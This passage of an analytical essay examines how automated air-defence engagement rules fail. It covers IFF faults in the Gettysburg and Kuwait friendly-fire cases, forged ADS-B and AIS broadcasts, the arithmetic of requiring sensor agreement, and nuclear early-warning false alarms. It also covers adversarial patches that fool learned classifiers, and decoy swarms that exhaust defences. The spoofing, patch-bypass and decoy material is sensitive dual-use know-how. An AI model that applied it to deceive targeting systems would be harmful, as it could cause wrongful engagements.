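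The Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Zulu. One hit a Super Hornet after its crew of two had ejected, and rescuers recovered them from the sea. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second Super Hornet, whose crew had their hands near the ejection handle. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. At 11:25 a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly "blue tracks" on a contact that others had called a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain did not order anyone to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

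Investigators blamed, among other things, an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The watch read the display as if the top row of the table above applied, when a lower row did. If the watch had known about the faults, they would have given the missing replies little weight and had a reason to ask the carrier which aircraft were still in the air.

The Navy's published accounts differ in emphasis. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, a lack of cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, but does not mention the equipment. The report itself held the captain responsible because his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, but it also cited the state of the IFF and data link and said that action at several levels could have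 prevented the shot. Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF problem also affected other ships and that the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The equipment faults and the crew's errors both seem necessary to explain the shot. Working equipment would probably have identified the jets, but The Washington Times also reports that the operators should have recognised them as friendly from "multiple data points".

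Before the report came out, Kevin Eyer, a retired officer who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described a possible mechanism in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. The report's published findings do not confirm every detail of his account. He says the ship automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge before any missile shot, and the system blocks the shot if the target returns a valid reply. By his account, an operator had received such a reply from the jet earlier. The ship then cut its radar coverage for the helicopter, and when the radar found the jet again, the crew labelled it an incoming missile. Eyer says software faults were delaying three kinds of message inside the ship's computer, including Mode 5 replies and Link 16 position reports.

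If Eyer is right, the last safeguard counted a missing IFF reply as unfriendly, as the faulty wording of Rule 7's condition F1 does. A broken interrogator gets no reply, so the weapon is as free to fire as it would be against a real missile. Eyer adds that ships under attack that night had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly", which is the weapons-free standard. The ship was applying this standard, which relies on IFF more than any other, while its IFF was broken.

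People aboard the Gettysburg decided to shoot, so an automatic mode was not to blame, but an engagement rule would have started from the same wrong identification.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM stated in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived.

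A fighter probably fired the shots, although "air defences" suggests a missile battery on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the episode, who told the magazine a day later that they believed at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival pointed to a heat-seeking missile with a fairly small warhead, fired from behind. Rogoway (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, relays a report that one Kuwaiti Hornet shot down all three aircraft.

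The official record does not yet reflect these reports. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire and cites only CENTCOM's statement from March. Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* in late September that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. It was also unclear in March whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on.

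New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* draws a lesson about AI from the incident, at least in its title. If a pilot fired, the incident is poor evidence about automated weapons, but better evidence about how to treat aircraft that give no friendly reply. The former pilot said that even if the F-15Es had been flying with their transponders off, this was "not a basis to engage those aircraft". A pilot who gets no friendly reply is supposed to go and look. A missile battery cannot do that, so its rule has to make it wait for other evidence or pass the question to somebody who can look.

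### Attackers that defenders did not call hostile

Defenders can also mistake an enemy craft for a friendly one. On 28 January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan. Officials at first told reporters that the defenders might have confused it with an American drone returning at about the same time. That explanation is uncertain, because later reporting on the military's early assessment suggested that the drone may have flown too low for the base to detect. If there was a mix-up, the base needed a better way to recognise its own drones, but no identification rule could have helped if nobody detected the attacking drone.

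The distinction is clearer in an attack on Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, the day before the F-15E losses. An Army review found that radar never detected the Iranian drone that killed six soldiers there, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

Two attacks on Israel in 2024 are firmer examples of mistaken identity. In July the Israeli air force detected a drone heading for Tel Aviv but did not intercept it, because nobody had classified it as hostile. The drone killed one man and injured ten others. Israel National News' *IDF initial inquiry* reports that the military blamed human error. In December a drone from Yemen hit a building in Yavne. A helicopter and other defences were ready, but the air force held fire because the drone might have been a civilian aircraft and because it had not been tracked continuously. Israel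 National News' *Yavne UAV strike* adds that the suspicious track was close to other aircraft not classified as hostile.

Holding fire at Yavne may have been reasonable given the information at the time, since people live under that airspace and airliners use it. The missing siren is harder to defend. The sirens stayed silent in both attacks, and at Yavne the inquiry traced this to the same missing "hostile" label that held back the interceptors. A false alarm sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, while a wrong engagement may destroy an airliner. If a false alarm is a hundredth as bad as a missed warning (an invented ratio), the threshold formula for firing, applied to sirens, says to sound them once the probability that an aircraft is hostile reaches 1 ÷ (1 + 100), or about 1 per cent. The air force's commander similarly concluded that warnings should go out widely even when nobody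 has clearly classified an aircraft.

### Civilian broadcasts

Civilian craft identify themselves by broadcasting. Most airliners carry ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast), which transmits the aircraft's identity, position, height and speed about twice a second. Larger ships carry a similar device, AIS (automatic identification system). Regulators designed both to prevent collisions, so any receiver can read their signals without a key.

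Neither system authenticates its messages, so a receiver can check that a message has the right format but not that it came from the craft it names. Someone with a laptop and a cheap radio transmitter can make a nonexistent airliner appear on the screen, or give an attack drone the identity of a scheduled flight. In June 2021 false AIS tracks showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while both ships were in port in Odesa. An automated weapon relying on those tracks would have registered a provocation that never took place.

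An aircraft can also broadcast a wrong position unintentionally. An airliner normally gets its ADS-B position from satellite navigation, so jamming or spoofing the navigation signal corrupts the broadcast. The aircraft may then disappear from the civilian air picture or appear many kilometres from where it is. Defenders often cause this themselves, because jamming satellite navigation is a standard way to stop drones.

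On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243, an Embraer 190, was flying from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian forces were defending the area against Ukrainian drones. Interference disrupted its satellite navigation and its ADS-B signal. Near Grozny, an explosion close to the aircraft damaged its controls. The crew flew it across the Caspian Sea, but it crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin said that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the airliner while air defences were tracking a Ukrainian drone.

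Putin's account does not make clear whether the defenders mistook the airliner for a drone or fired at a drone without accounting for the airliner nearby. Rule 7 tests for these errors separately, in F1 and F2. An ADS-B check could have failed on both tests because the computer would have lacked a reliable position for the airliner. Keeping airliners away before the shooting began would have been better protection. A drafter can make this a condition of activation, so that automatic fire stays off until air traffic control has closed the airspace and confirmed that the last civilian flight has left.

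A civilian broadcast that agrees with the radar is a good reason for the firing rule to stop automatic fire and hand the track to a person. But such broadcasts are easy to forge, so this protection should depend on what the craft does next. The rule should give no weight to a missing broadcast, especially where the defender is jamming.

### Rules for an identification system that can fail

Rule 7 allowed the computer to treat an object as not friendly after three unanswered challenges "with working equipment". The Gettysburg's watch thought their equipment was working. So the rule has to require a test of the equipment as well as the target. The natural test is to challenge aircraft whose identity the crew already know. F1 might then read as follows, with invented values.

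```
F1  the object is friendly

    TRUE      a valid coded reply in the last 30 s
    FALSE     three challenges unanswered, no jamming, and
              in the last 10 min at least 9 out of 10
              challenges to known friends drew a valid reply
    UNKNOWN   anything else
```

A system failure should show up quickly. If a working system gets a reply from a friend 95 per cent of the time, and missed replies are independent, the chance that three known friends in a row stay silent is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. Three silent friends in a row are therefore a strong sign that something is wrong with the system. If too few known friends are in range to run the test, F1 stays unknown.

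When the test fails, the weapon should require more evidence before it fires. A commander could move from weapons free to weapons tight, and the rule could limit automatic fire to tracks that no friendly aircraft in the area can produce, such as one at Mach 2 and 15 metres above the water. The change should appear on every operator's display, and an incoming watch should have to acknowledge it before taking over.

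An attacker can exploit this tightening by jamming the IFF to trigger it, then sending a missile slow enough to be mistaken for a jet. The ship can recover some protection by sending its own aircraft out of the threatened sector, so that a track there with no IFF reply is much less likely to be a friend.

Friendly aircraft can also be recognised by flying a return corridor, a route with a set height, speed and sequence of turns. The rule forbids automatic fire at anything that follows it. The Defense Science Board asked for such corridors after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. An enemy who watches for a few nights can learn a fixed corridor and send a drone down it, so the procedure has to change. If, for example, commanders pick one of eight turn patterns at random for each mission, an attacker who knows all eight has a one in eight chance of guessing right. An aircraft that leaves the corridor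 should not be treated as hostile for that reason alone, because a pilot with a damaged wing or little fuel may be unable to fly the turns.

Counting aircraft takes even less effort. If 24 took off and 21 have landed, three friendly aircraft are still in the air, whatever the IFF display shows. People on the Gettysburg believed that the number was zero. A rule could require confirmation of the count from the carrier before the sky is treated as empty of friendly aircraft.

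Crews should test each aircraft's IFF after take-off, while everyone still knows which aircraft it is. A check on the deck misses faults that appear in flight, possibly without warning to the crew. If the ship gets no reply, the aircraft can turn back, or it can carry on if the missing reply is noted in the system and the aircraft is given a separate return route. The aircraft should repeat the test on the way home, before it comes within range of the missiles. Each test also checks the ship's interrogator.

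No single friendly signal should protect a track permanently. Two tracks can cross, and the computer may attach the friend's label to the attacker. A drone can follow a returning jet so closely that the radar sees one object. An enemy may have captured a transponder. The reply in F1 therefore expires after 30 seconds, and the computer should challenge again whenever two tracks merge or the radar loses one and finds it later.

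When a friendly reply expires, the computer should mark the track as unknown but keep a record of the reply. An aircraft flying at 150 metres per second that disappears for a minute will reappear within 9 kilometres of where the radar last detected it. A new track within that distance, moving at a speed the aircraft could fly, may well be the same friendly aircraft. If Eyer's account of the Gettysburg is correct, such a rule would have given the crew a reason to stop, because the ship had already received the jet's reply once that night.

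## Requiring agreement between sensors that can be deceived

The checks on friendly aircraft all rely on accurate data from the ship's sensors. An adversary can interfere with the sensors too, so a natural precaution is to let the weapon fire only when two sensors agree. The protection this gives depends on the kind of deception and on whether the same trick works on both sensors.

### What a deception does to the rule

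Engineers usually sort deceptions by technique, such as jamming or camouflage. Sorting them by their effect on the track is more useful to a drafter, because the computer applies the rule only to the track.

| Effect on the track | Effect on Rule 7 | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| False object: a track with no real object behind it | Every condition may be true, so the ship fires at nothing | A second sensor that relies on a different physical property |
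| Hidden object: no track at all | The computer never applies the rule | Another kind of sensor; treating a jammed sector as unknown, not empty |
| Wrong position or speed | C1, C2, M1 or M2 gets the wrong value | Comparing the sensors' measurements as well as their detections |
| Wrong class | One kind of object passes the tests for another | Giving measured movement more weight than a label |

Some of these effects also have natural causes. In 1960, an American warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers.

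Sensors can agree that an object is present even when its measured position is wrong. Suppose a ship's radar places an object 12 kilometres away, closing at 300 metres per second, and an infrared camera sees something on the same bearing. This satisfies a rule that only counts detections. The object appears to be 40 seconds from impact, which makes Rule 7's condition M1 (under 60 seconds) true. But if a nearby ship's radar places the same object 20 kilometres away, then by that measurement it is 67 seconds from impact and M1 is false. The computer should treat M1 as unknown when two measurements differ by more than the sensors' normal errors.

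In January 1995, a misidentified research rocket caused alarm in Russia. NASA and Norwegian scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, and Russian radars tracked it. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that its height, speed and discarded stages resembled those of an American Trident missile. A second radar of the same type would probably have given the same result. Russia's satellites were more useful because they monitored the American missile fields and could show that nothing had been launched from them.

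False objects are a reason to demand more agreement before firing, and hidden objects are a reason to demand less.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Two hypothetical sensors each detect 95 per cent of attackers and raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless objects. If their errors are independent, as this example assumes for now, a weapon that requires both to report an attacker detects 90.25 per cent of attackers (0.95 × 0.95) and raises a false alarm on 0.01 per cent of harmless objects (0.01 × 0.01).

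If either sensor is enough, an attacker gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of the time. Detection rises to 99.75 per cent, but the false alarm rate also rises, to 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99 per cent.

With three sensors, the rule can require at least two to agree. An attacker is detected if all three sensors detect it or if exactly two do, which can happen in three ways. The probability of detection is therefore 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or about 99.3 per cent. The same calculation for false alarms, 0.01³ + 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, gives about 0.03 per cent.

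| Agreement required | Attackers detected | Harmless objects flagged | Flagged out of 10,000 harmless objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 95% | 1% | 100 |
| Both of two | 90.25% | 0.01% | 1 |
| Either of two | 99.75% | 1.99% | 199 |
| Two of three | 99.3% | 0.03% | 3 |

These figures cover only random errors. If an adversary controls one of the three sensors and makes it report an attacker every time, a false alarm from either of the other two supplies the second vote, and the false alarm rate rises about 67-fold, from 0.03 to 1.99 per cent. If the adversary blinds the sensor instead, both of the others have to detect the attacker, and the detection rate falls to 90.25 per cent.

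| Agreement required | Harmless objects flagged when the adversary forges one sensor | Attackers detected when the adversary blinds one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 1% | 0% |
| Either of two | 100% | 95% |
| Two of three | 1.99% | 90.25% |

With only two sensors, each rule has one attack that defeats it completely. Blinding one sensor stops the weapon from firing under the "both" rule, and forging one sensor's readings makes it fire at everything under the "either" rule. The two-of-three rule performs worse under either attack but keeps working unless the adversary controls two sensors. This is the main argument for paying for a third sensor.

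The second table assumes that a blinded sensor reports "no attacker". If the sensor can detect the jamming, it should report "unknown". A two-of-three rule then returns the middle of the three reports, ordered on Rule 7's scale of true, unknown and false. When one sensor reports "unknown" and the other two agree, the rule returns their answer. When the other two disagree, the result is unknown and the rule's default applies.

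Accepting a report from either remaining sensor when the third drops out restores detection to 99.75 per cent, but it also raises false alarms to 1.99 per cent, the same as when the adversary forges a sensor. An adversary who wanted the weapon to fire wrongly would then need only to jam one sensor, which is usually easier than forging its reports.

Agreement between sensors is useful only if they have detected the same object. A false radar track and a real bird on roughly the same bearing do not corroborate each other, so the rule must state how closely two reports have to match in place and time. If the margin is too wide, unrelated objects in a busy sky will often appear to confirm each other.

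### When one cause misleads both sensors

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is valid only if the two sensors make their mistakes for unrelated reasons. Suppose that some deception fools both sensors at once on 0.5 per cent of harmless objects. The false-alarm rate of the "both" rule becomes

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.51 per cent

which is about fifty times the original 0.01 per cent. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or deception misleads several supposedly independent sensors. By Bayes' rule, with one missile for every 4,000 aircraft, agreement between two independent sensors would mean a 69 per cent chance that the object is a missile. With the shared weakness, the chance is about 4 per cent.

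Adding more sensors of the same kind hardly helps. If a third sensor can be deceived by the same trick and the rule requires all three to agree, false alarms fall only from 0.51 to 0.50 per cent, while detection drops to about 86 per cent. Replacing the second sensor with one that the trick does not affect works much better. The first sensor then misidentifies about 1.5 per cent of harmless objects and the second about 1 per cent, so both misidentify the same object about 0.015 per cent of the time. Three similar sensors therefore raise more than thirty times as many false alarms as two different ones.

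The figure of 0.5 per cent is also an average. An adversary who has found a trick that works on both sensors can save it for one night and use it on every object, so a low rate of joint errors in peacetime trials is a poor guide to the rate during such an attack.

Sensors can share a weakness even when they don't use the same radar band. They may share a power supply or get their position from the same satellite navigation signal. A camera steered by the radar can check a radar track, but it will seldom find an attacker that the radar has missed. An operator who already knows what the radar indicated may see the same thing in the camera's picture, much as the Vincennes crew reported a descent after someone had announced an F-14. Drafters can go through the sensors in pairs and ask what single event would mislead both. If an adversary could cause that event, the rule should count the pair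 as one sensor.

### Heat and radar in nuclear early warning

Nuclear early-warning staffs have dealt with this problem for decades. The American practice, called dual phenomenology, is to detect a missile with two physically different kinds of sensor. Satellites pick up the infrared glow of the missile's exhaust soon after launch, and radars later detect the missile itself. Reflected sunlight can look like exhaust to a satellite, but it does not produce a radar echo moving along a missile's path. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction that measures warning coverage by the ability to detect launches in both ways. A newer instruction may have replaced it.

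The same document sets a looser standard for shorter-range missiles aimed at forces in a theatre of war. These missiles arrive quickly, so commanders accept more false reports in return for earlier warning. The warnings mainly help people take cover, so the policy is a precedent for letting one sensor's report trigger sirens but not weapons fire.

Dual phenomenology gives no protection against faults in the computers that handle the sensors' data, which is where the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet missile attack. According to the GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), simulated data had entered the live warning computers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the familiar version, in which a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National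 Security Archive disputes this, saying that software for testing the computers had somehow reached the live display and that NORAD could not reproduce the failure.

Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, first heard that 250 missiles were on their way, then 2,200. According to a colleague's memoir, he was a minute from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. Neither the radar sites nor the raw satellite data showed an attack, but NORAD had already launched ten fighters.

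In June 1980 a faulty component in a communications computer began replacing zeros with other numbers in routine test messages, which had the same format as real attack warnings but listed zero missiles. Command posts received reports of 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Commanders again called off the alert because the sensors themselves showed nothing unusual.

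The Soviet Union had a similar false alarm in January 1978, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). The commander of a radar unit ran his computer in training mode during an official's visit. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff before another command centre cancelled it.

In all these cases, one computer could create the appearance of an attack that no sensor had detected. The American officers avoided the error by checking the sensors themselves. An engagement rule can automate this check if each sensor's report reaches the weapon by a separate route and the weapon compares the merged track with those reports. The rule should never count a single merged track as agreement between two sensors.

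NORAD's repairs also suit a warship or a missile battery. NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million so that nobody would test software on the live system. It gave its command post a display of the messages its computers were sending to others, and it changed the test messages so they no longer looked like attack warnings with the numbers left blank.

The alarm of 26 September 1983, by contrast, began with a sensor, a Soviet early-warning satellite that reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm. Forden and colleagues infer that high clouds over an American missile base had reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared detector. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting, which is compatible with that explanation. If sunlight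 caused all five reports, the last four added almost no evidence of an attack, even though five launches looked more convincing than one.

Petrov had only weak ways to check the alarm. The satellite's visual picture did not confirm a launch. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that the ground radars showed nothing, but they would have picked up real missiles only minutes later, so the lack of a detection was not yet strong evidence. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, writes that readings from other satellites matched the first, but Podvig's account and the one he wrote with Forden and Postol describe only one satellite. Even if other satellites did match, their readings were poor confirmation, because the satellites were of the same design and would probably have shared the same software fault.

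The Soviet Union apparently responded by using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that two satellites always viewed the missile fields from very different angles. Both detected infrared light, but sunlight reflecting off a cloud towards one would not reach the other at the same moment. This made them independent with respect to the fault that had caused the alarm, though they might still have shared other faults.

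Podvig considers the danger in 1983 "somewhat exaggerated". Soviet procedure was to wait for positive confirmation, typically the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before ordering a launch. Such evidence is very hard to fake, but a ship defending itself cannot wait for the equivalent, the first missile hitting it.

Waiting for a second sensor takes time. Soviet radars could give perhaps 15 minutes' warning of an attack and satellites perhaps 30, so waiting for radar confirmation would have used up about half the available time. The Mitchell Institute (2022), an air-power think tank, argues that American ground radars cannot track new low-flying hypersonic missiles early enough to provide warning and direct defences. If so, a weapon that always had to wait for both infrared and radar detection might fire too late.

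The computer should therefore work out whether the second sensor could have seen the object. If the object is below a radar's horizon, the radar's failure to detect it should not count as evidence against an attack. A drafter who expects such missiles needs another source of confirmation, such as an airborne radar or a second satellite at a different angle. Using physically different sensors does not guarantee that one type will always be more reliable. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four false alarms. Three were resolved when satellites showed no attack, but in the fourth a satellite system was at fault.

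### Classifiers that learn from examples

A defensive weapon may also use a learned classifier, a program that adjusts its internal settings on thousands of labelled pictures until it labels most of them correctly. Nobody specifies which features it should use, so it may rely on details a person would ignore. An adversary can exploit this with an adversarial pattern, a computer-generated design meant to make the classifier give the wrong answer, though a person would usually still recognise the object.

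The best-known form is the adversarial patch, a pattern that covers only part of the scene. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) credits Brown and colleagues with introducing it in 2017. Depending on its pattern, a patch can make the program overlook an object or misclassify it, two of the effects in the first table. The patch doesn't affect the radar track, but a rule that depends on the camera's label will give the wrong result.

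Early researchers mostly altered the image files themselves, which an adversary outside the ship cannot normally do. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) tested patches against a program that finds vehicles in aerial pictures, and compared their effect when added digitally with their effect when photographed from the air. Preparing the patches for simulated weather did not necessarily make them more effective. A digital test alone therefore cannot show how dangerous an attack is, or how well a defence works, once distance, light and movement affect the picture. The targets were vehicles seen from above, so the results apply only loosely to a ship's camera watching a drone against the sky.

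Radar images may have the same weakness. *SAIPAS* (2025) studied classifiers that recognise targets in synthetic aperture radar images, which a moving radar builds up from many echoes. It tested attacks intended to work from different viewing angles, including attacks on classifiers the attacker had not seen. The tests were simulations, so they do not show how well the attacks would work in the field. But if a pattern made for one classifier also fools another, this is a common-cause failure, and adding a second classifier gives less protection than it appears to.

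Researchers have proposed many defences, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists best results for several patch defences that range from 47 to 93.5 per cent. These results come from different image sets and attacks, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. A more demanding test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the pattern to get round it. This is the relevant test for a weapon because an adversary may capture the equipment or learn how it works by watching it.

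*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) ran this comparison and found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences. Among defences that try to locate the patch in the image, only PAD was largely unaffected, and SAC was easy to bypass. Two kinds of defence did relatively well. Some look for properties that patches generally need to be effective, so an attacker who removes those properties weakens the patch. Others, such as DIFFender, use a complex, randomised program, which makes it harder for an attacker to design a patch against them. DIFFender did better than NutNet, a similar defence without the randomness.

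Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee, but only against the attacks that their assumptions cover. DetectorGuard, which the 2025 survey describes as the first of its kind for object detection, is provably robust against small patches that hide objects. It works rather like an agreement rule, in that one program marks the places where some object seems to be present and an ordinary detector must then account for each of them. If it cannot, the system flags a possible attack. The protection reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 1 per cent. But the guarantee does not cover false objects, and the researchers tested DetectorGuard on everyday photographs and road scenes.

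### What a learned label is worth

A classifier's accuracy in ordinary tests can be misleading once an adversary is involved. Suppose a classifier labels 98 per cent of attack drones and 1 per cent of harmless objects as "attack drones" (invented figures). The label then multiplies the odds that an object is an attack drone by 98. The absence of a label divides those odds by about 50, because 2 per cent of attack drones go unlabelled, compared with 99 per cent of harmless objects.

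Now suppose that half the attack drones carry a pattern that hides them from the classifier, so that it labels only 49 per cent of all attack drones. A positive label still multiplies the odds that an object is an attack drone by 49, but a missing label only divides them by about 2. A missing label used to be good evidence that an object was safe, and now it is almost no evidence. If the adversary instead made harmless objects look like attackers, the positive label would lose its value. The weight a rule gives to a label should therefore depend on who would benefit from forging it.

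A learned label should therefore count as one piece of evidence and never be enough by itself to permit fire. As another invented example, a rule for drones might use the following evidence.

Radar measures the speed, height and course of an attack drone (E1), an infrared camera shows a heat source at the same place (E2), and a classifier labels the camera's picture "attack drone" (E3).

any one true                   alert the crew
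any two true                   recommend firing
E1 true, and E2 or E3 true     fire automatically, if the rest
                               of the rule also permits it
```

An ordinary two-of-three rule would be a mistake here because E2 and E3 come from the same camera. An adversary who fed that camera a false picture could satisfy the rule and make the weapon fire at any object they chose. Requiring E1, which comes from the radar, for automatic fire limits the damage. If the radar wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless objects, an adversary who deceives only the camera can cause automatic fire at no more than 1 per cent of them.

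The drawback of requiring radar evidence is that the weapon will not fire automatically on an attacker who hides from the radar. The crew would still get an alert or a recommendation from the camera and could fire manually if they had time. Blinding the camera makes both E2 and E3 unknown, so the rule's default applies to a radar contact.

If the classifier labels an object an airliner, the rule should require the weapon to hold fire and hand the track to a person, as it would for a civilian broadcast. If the label and the radar clearly contradict each other, the system should alert the crew immediately. For example, if the classifier labels an object a fishing boat but the radar shows it moving at 300 metres per second, either the classifier or the radar is wrong, and someone may have caused the error deliberately.

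## Denying an adversary any gain from provoking or exhausting the weapon

Comparing sensors protects against spoofing, in which an adversary feeds a sensor false signals so that the weapon misjudges what is there. It does much less against triggering, in which an adversary deliberately makes the weapon fire for the adversary's own benefit, because the sensors may be correctly detecting a real object. Protection against triggering has to come from the engagement rule, which must account for what the adversary gains from the shot.

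### Drawing fire, borrowing a shield and testing the limit

On 9 June 1982, during its invasion of Lebanon, Israel attacked 19 Syrian missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley. By the usual account, it first sent drones that looked like strike aircraft on radar. The Syrian crews switched on their tracking radars and fired. The radar signals revealed the batteries' positions, and Israeli missiles and jets struck while the crews were still reloading. Israel destroyed most of the batteries within about two hours.

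The plan included some spoofing, because the drones imitated jets. But even a crew that recognised a drone would have revealed its position by shooting it down. Russia now uses cheap drones over Ukraine in a similar way. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) reports that some of them carry reconnaissance equipment and help locate Ukrainian radars.

An adversary can also gain by putting a third party in the line of fire. On 17 September 2018, four Israeli F-16s attacked a target near Latakia in Syria while a Russian Il-20, a large surveillance aircraft, was returning to its base nearby. A Syrian S-200 missile hit the Il-20 and killed all 15 people on board. Russia's defence ministry said the Israeli pilots had used the Il-20 as cover and that Israel had given only one minute's warning. The Israeli military replied that the Il-20 had not been in the area of the strike, that its jets were back in Israeli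 airspace when Syria launched the missile, and that the Syrian batteries had fired without checking for Russian aircraft. President Vladimir Putin was milder than his ministry, calling the loss the result of a chain of tragic accidental circumstances.

The two governments disagree about Israel's conduct, but on either account the Syrian battery fired without ruling out a friendly aircraft. Under Rule 7, the invented rule for incoming missiles, the battery would have held fire if the Israeli jets were already leaving, because they no longer met the conditions on time and course. If they were flying close to the Il-20, its only protection would have been condition F2, which forbids fire when a friendly aircraft is within 2 kilometres of the line of fire. That margin may be too small, because an S-200 missile steers by radar reflections and, as the Russian ministry pointed out, an Il-20 reflects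 far more radar energy than an F-16. The clear zone should therefore cover everything the missile might home in on after launch.

Widening the zone makes it easier for an attacker to shelter behind an airliner. A defender can reduce this advantage by passing the target to another battery with a clear line of fire, or by waiting for the two aircraft to separate. If neither is possible, a person has to decide whether to fire and risk hitting the airliner, or hold fire and risk letting the attack through.

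An adversary who knows a threshold can also stay just below it. In April 2016, two Russian Su-24 jets repeatedly flew low past the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic Sea, at one point within about 30 feet by the American account. American officials described the flights as simulated attacks but said the jets carried no visible weapons. Secretary of State John Kerry said the rules of engagement would have allowed the ship to shoot them down. The crew held fire, and Russia said its pilots had followed safety rules. The pilots had practised an attack run at little risk, and every harmless pass makes it harder for a crew to recognise a real attack that begins the same way.

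An encoded rule could have led to a worse result than the crew's decision did. A Su-24 flying straight at the ship at 250 metres per second, 100 metres above the water and with no friendly reply, satisfies every condition of Rule 7, so in automatic mode the ship would have fired at an apparently unarmed jet in peacetime. A captain can hold fire on a flight that a computer would shoot at, and an adversary who wants an incident needs only to find out which of them is in control.

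### What decoys do to the arithmetic of firing

Decoys exploit the cost of firing. Suppose that an interceptor costs 4, a weapon that gets through does damage of 20, and a shot succeeds 80 per cent of the time (all values invented). Let *p* be the probability that an object is a real weapon. Firing prevents expected damage of *p* × 0.8 × 20 = 16*p*, so it pays when

16*p* > 4, or *p* > 25%

If the attacker sends four decoys with each real weapon and the defender cannot tell them apart, *p* is 20 per cent and under the formula the defender should hold fire. The next table gives the defender's expected loss per real weapon, including the cost of interceptors.

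| Decoys per real weapon | Share that is real | Loss from firing once at every object | Loss from holding fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 50% | 12 | 20 |
| 2 | 33% | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 20% | 24 | 20 |

With four decoys, holding fire is the cheaper choice, and the attacking weapon gets through. The decoys can be cheap. According to Kyiv Independent's *Russia uses cheap decoy drones to overload Ukraine's air defense*, Ukrainian military intelligence put the price of the Gerbera, a Russian decoy made of plywood and foam, at a tenth of that of a Shahed attack drone. Sending four Gerberas with each Shahed therefore adds 40 per cent to its cost.

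In late 2022 Russia planned to mix armed drones with dozens of decoys that look the same on radar, under the name Operation False Target, according to Ukrinform's *AP*, a summary of an Associated Press investigation. The share of decoys seems to have peaked in 2024. The Washington Times (2024) cites a British estimate that up to 60 per cent of the drones launched that November were decoys. A Ukrainian Air Force spokesman put the share at about 40 per cent in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 3,065 strike drones among 5,131 launches, which also leaves 40 per cent as decoys. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation's monitor of the air war gives 35 per cent for April 2026, and Militarnyi gives 30 to 40 per cent for May.

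Later figures are harder to interpret. *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (UA.News, 2026) reports the General Staff's count of 6,473 Shahed strike drones for that month, while the Air Force counted more than 8,700 drones of all kinds. The difference suggests that about a quarter were not Shaheds, but the two organisations may not count in the same way. The totals for the last full week of November do not separate decoys from attack drones.

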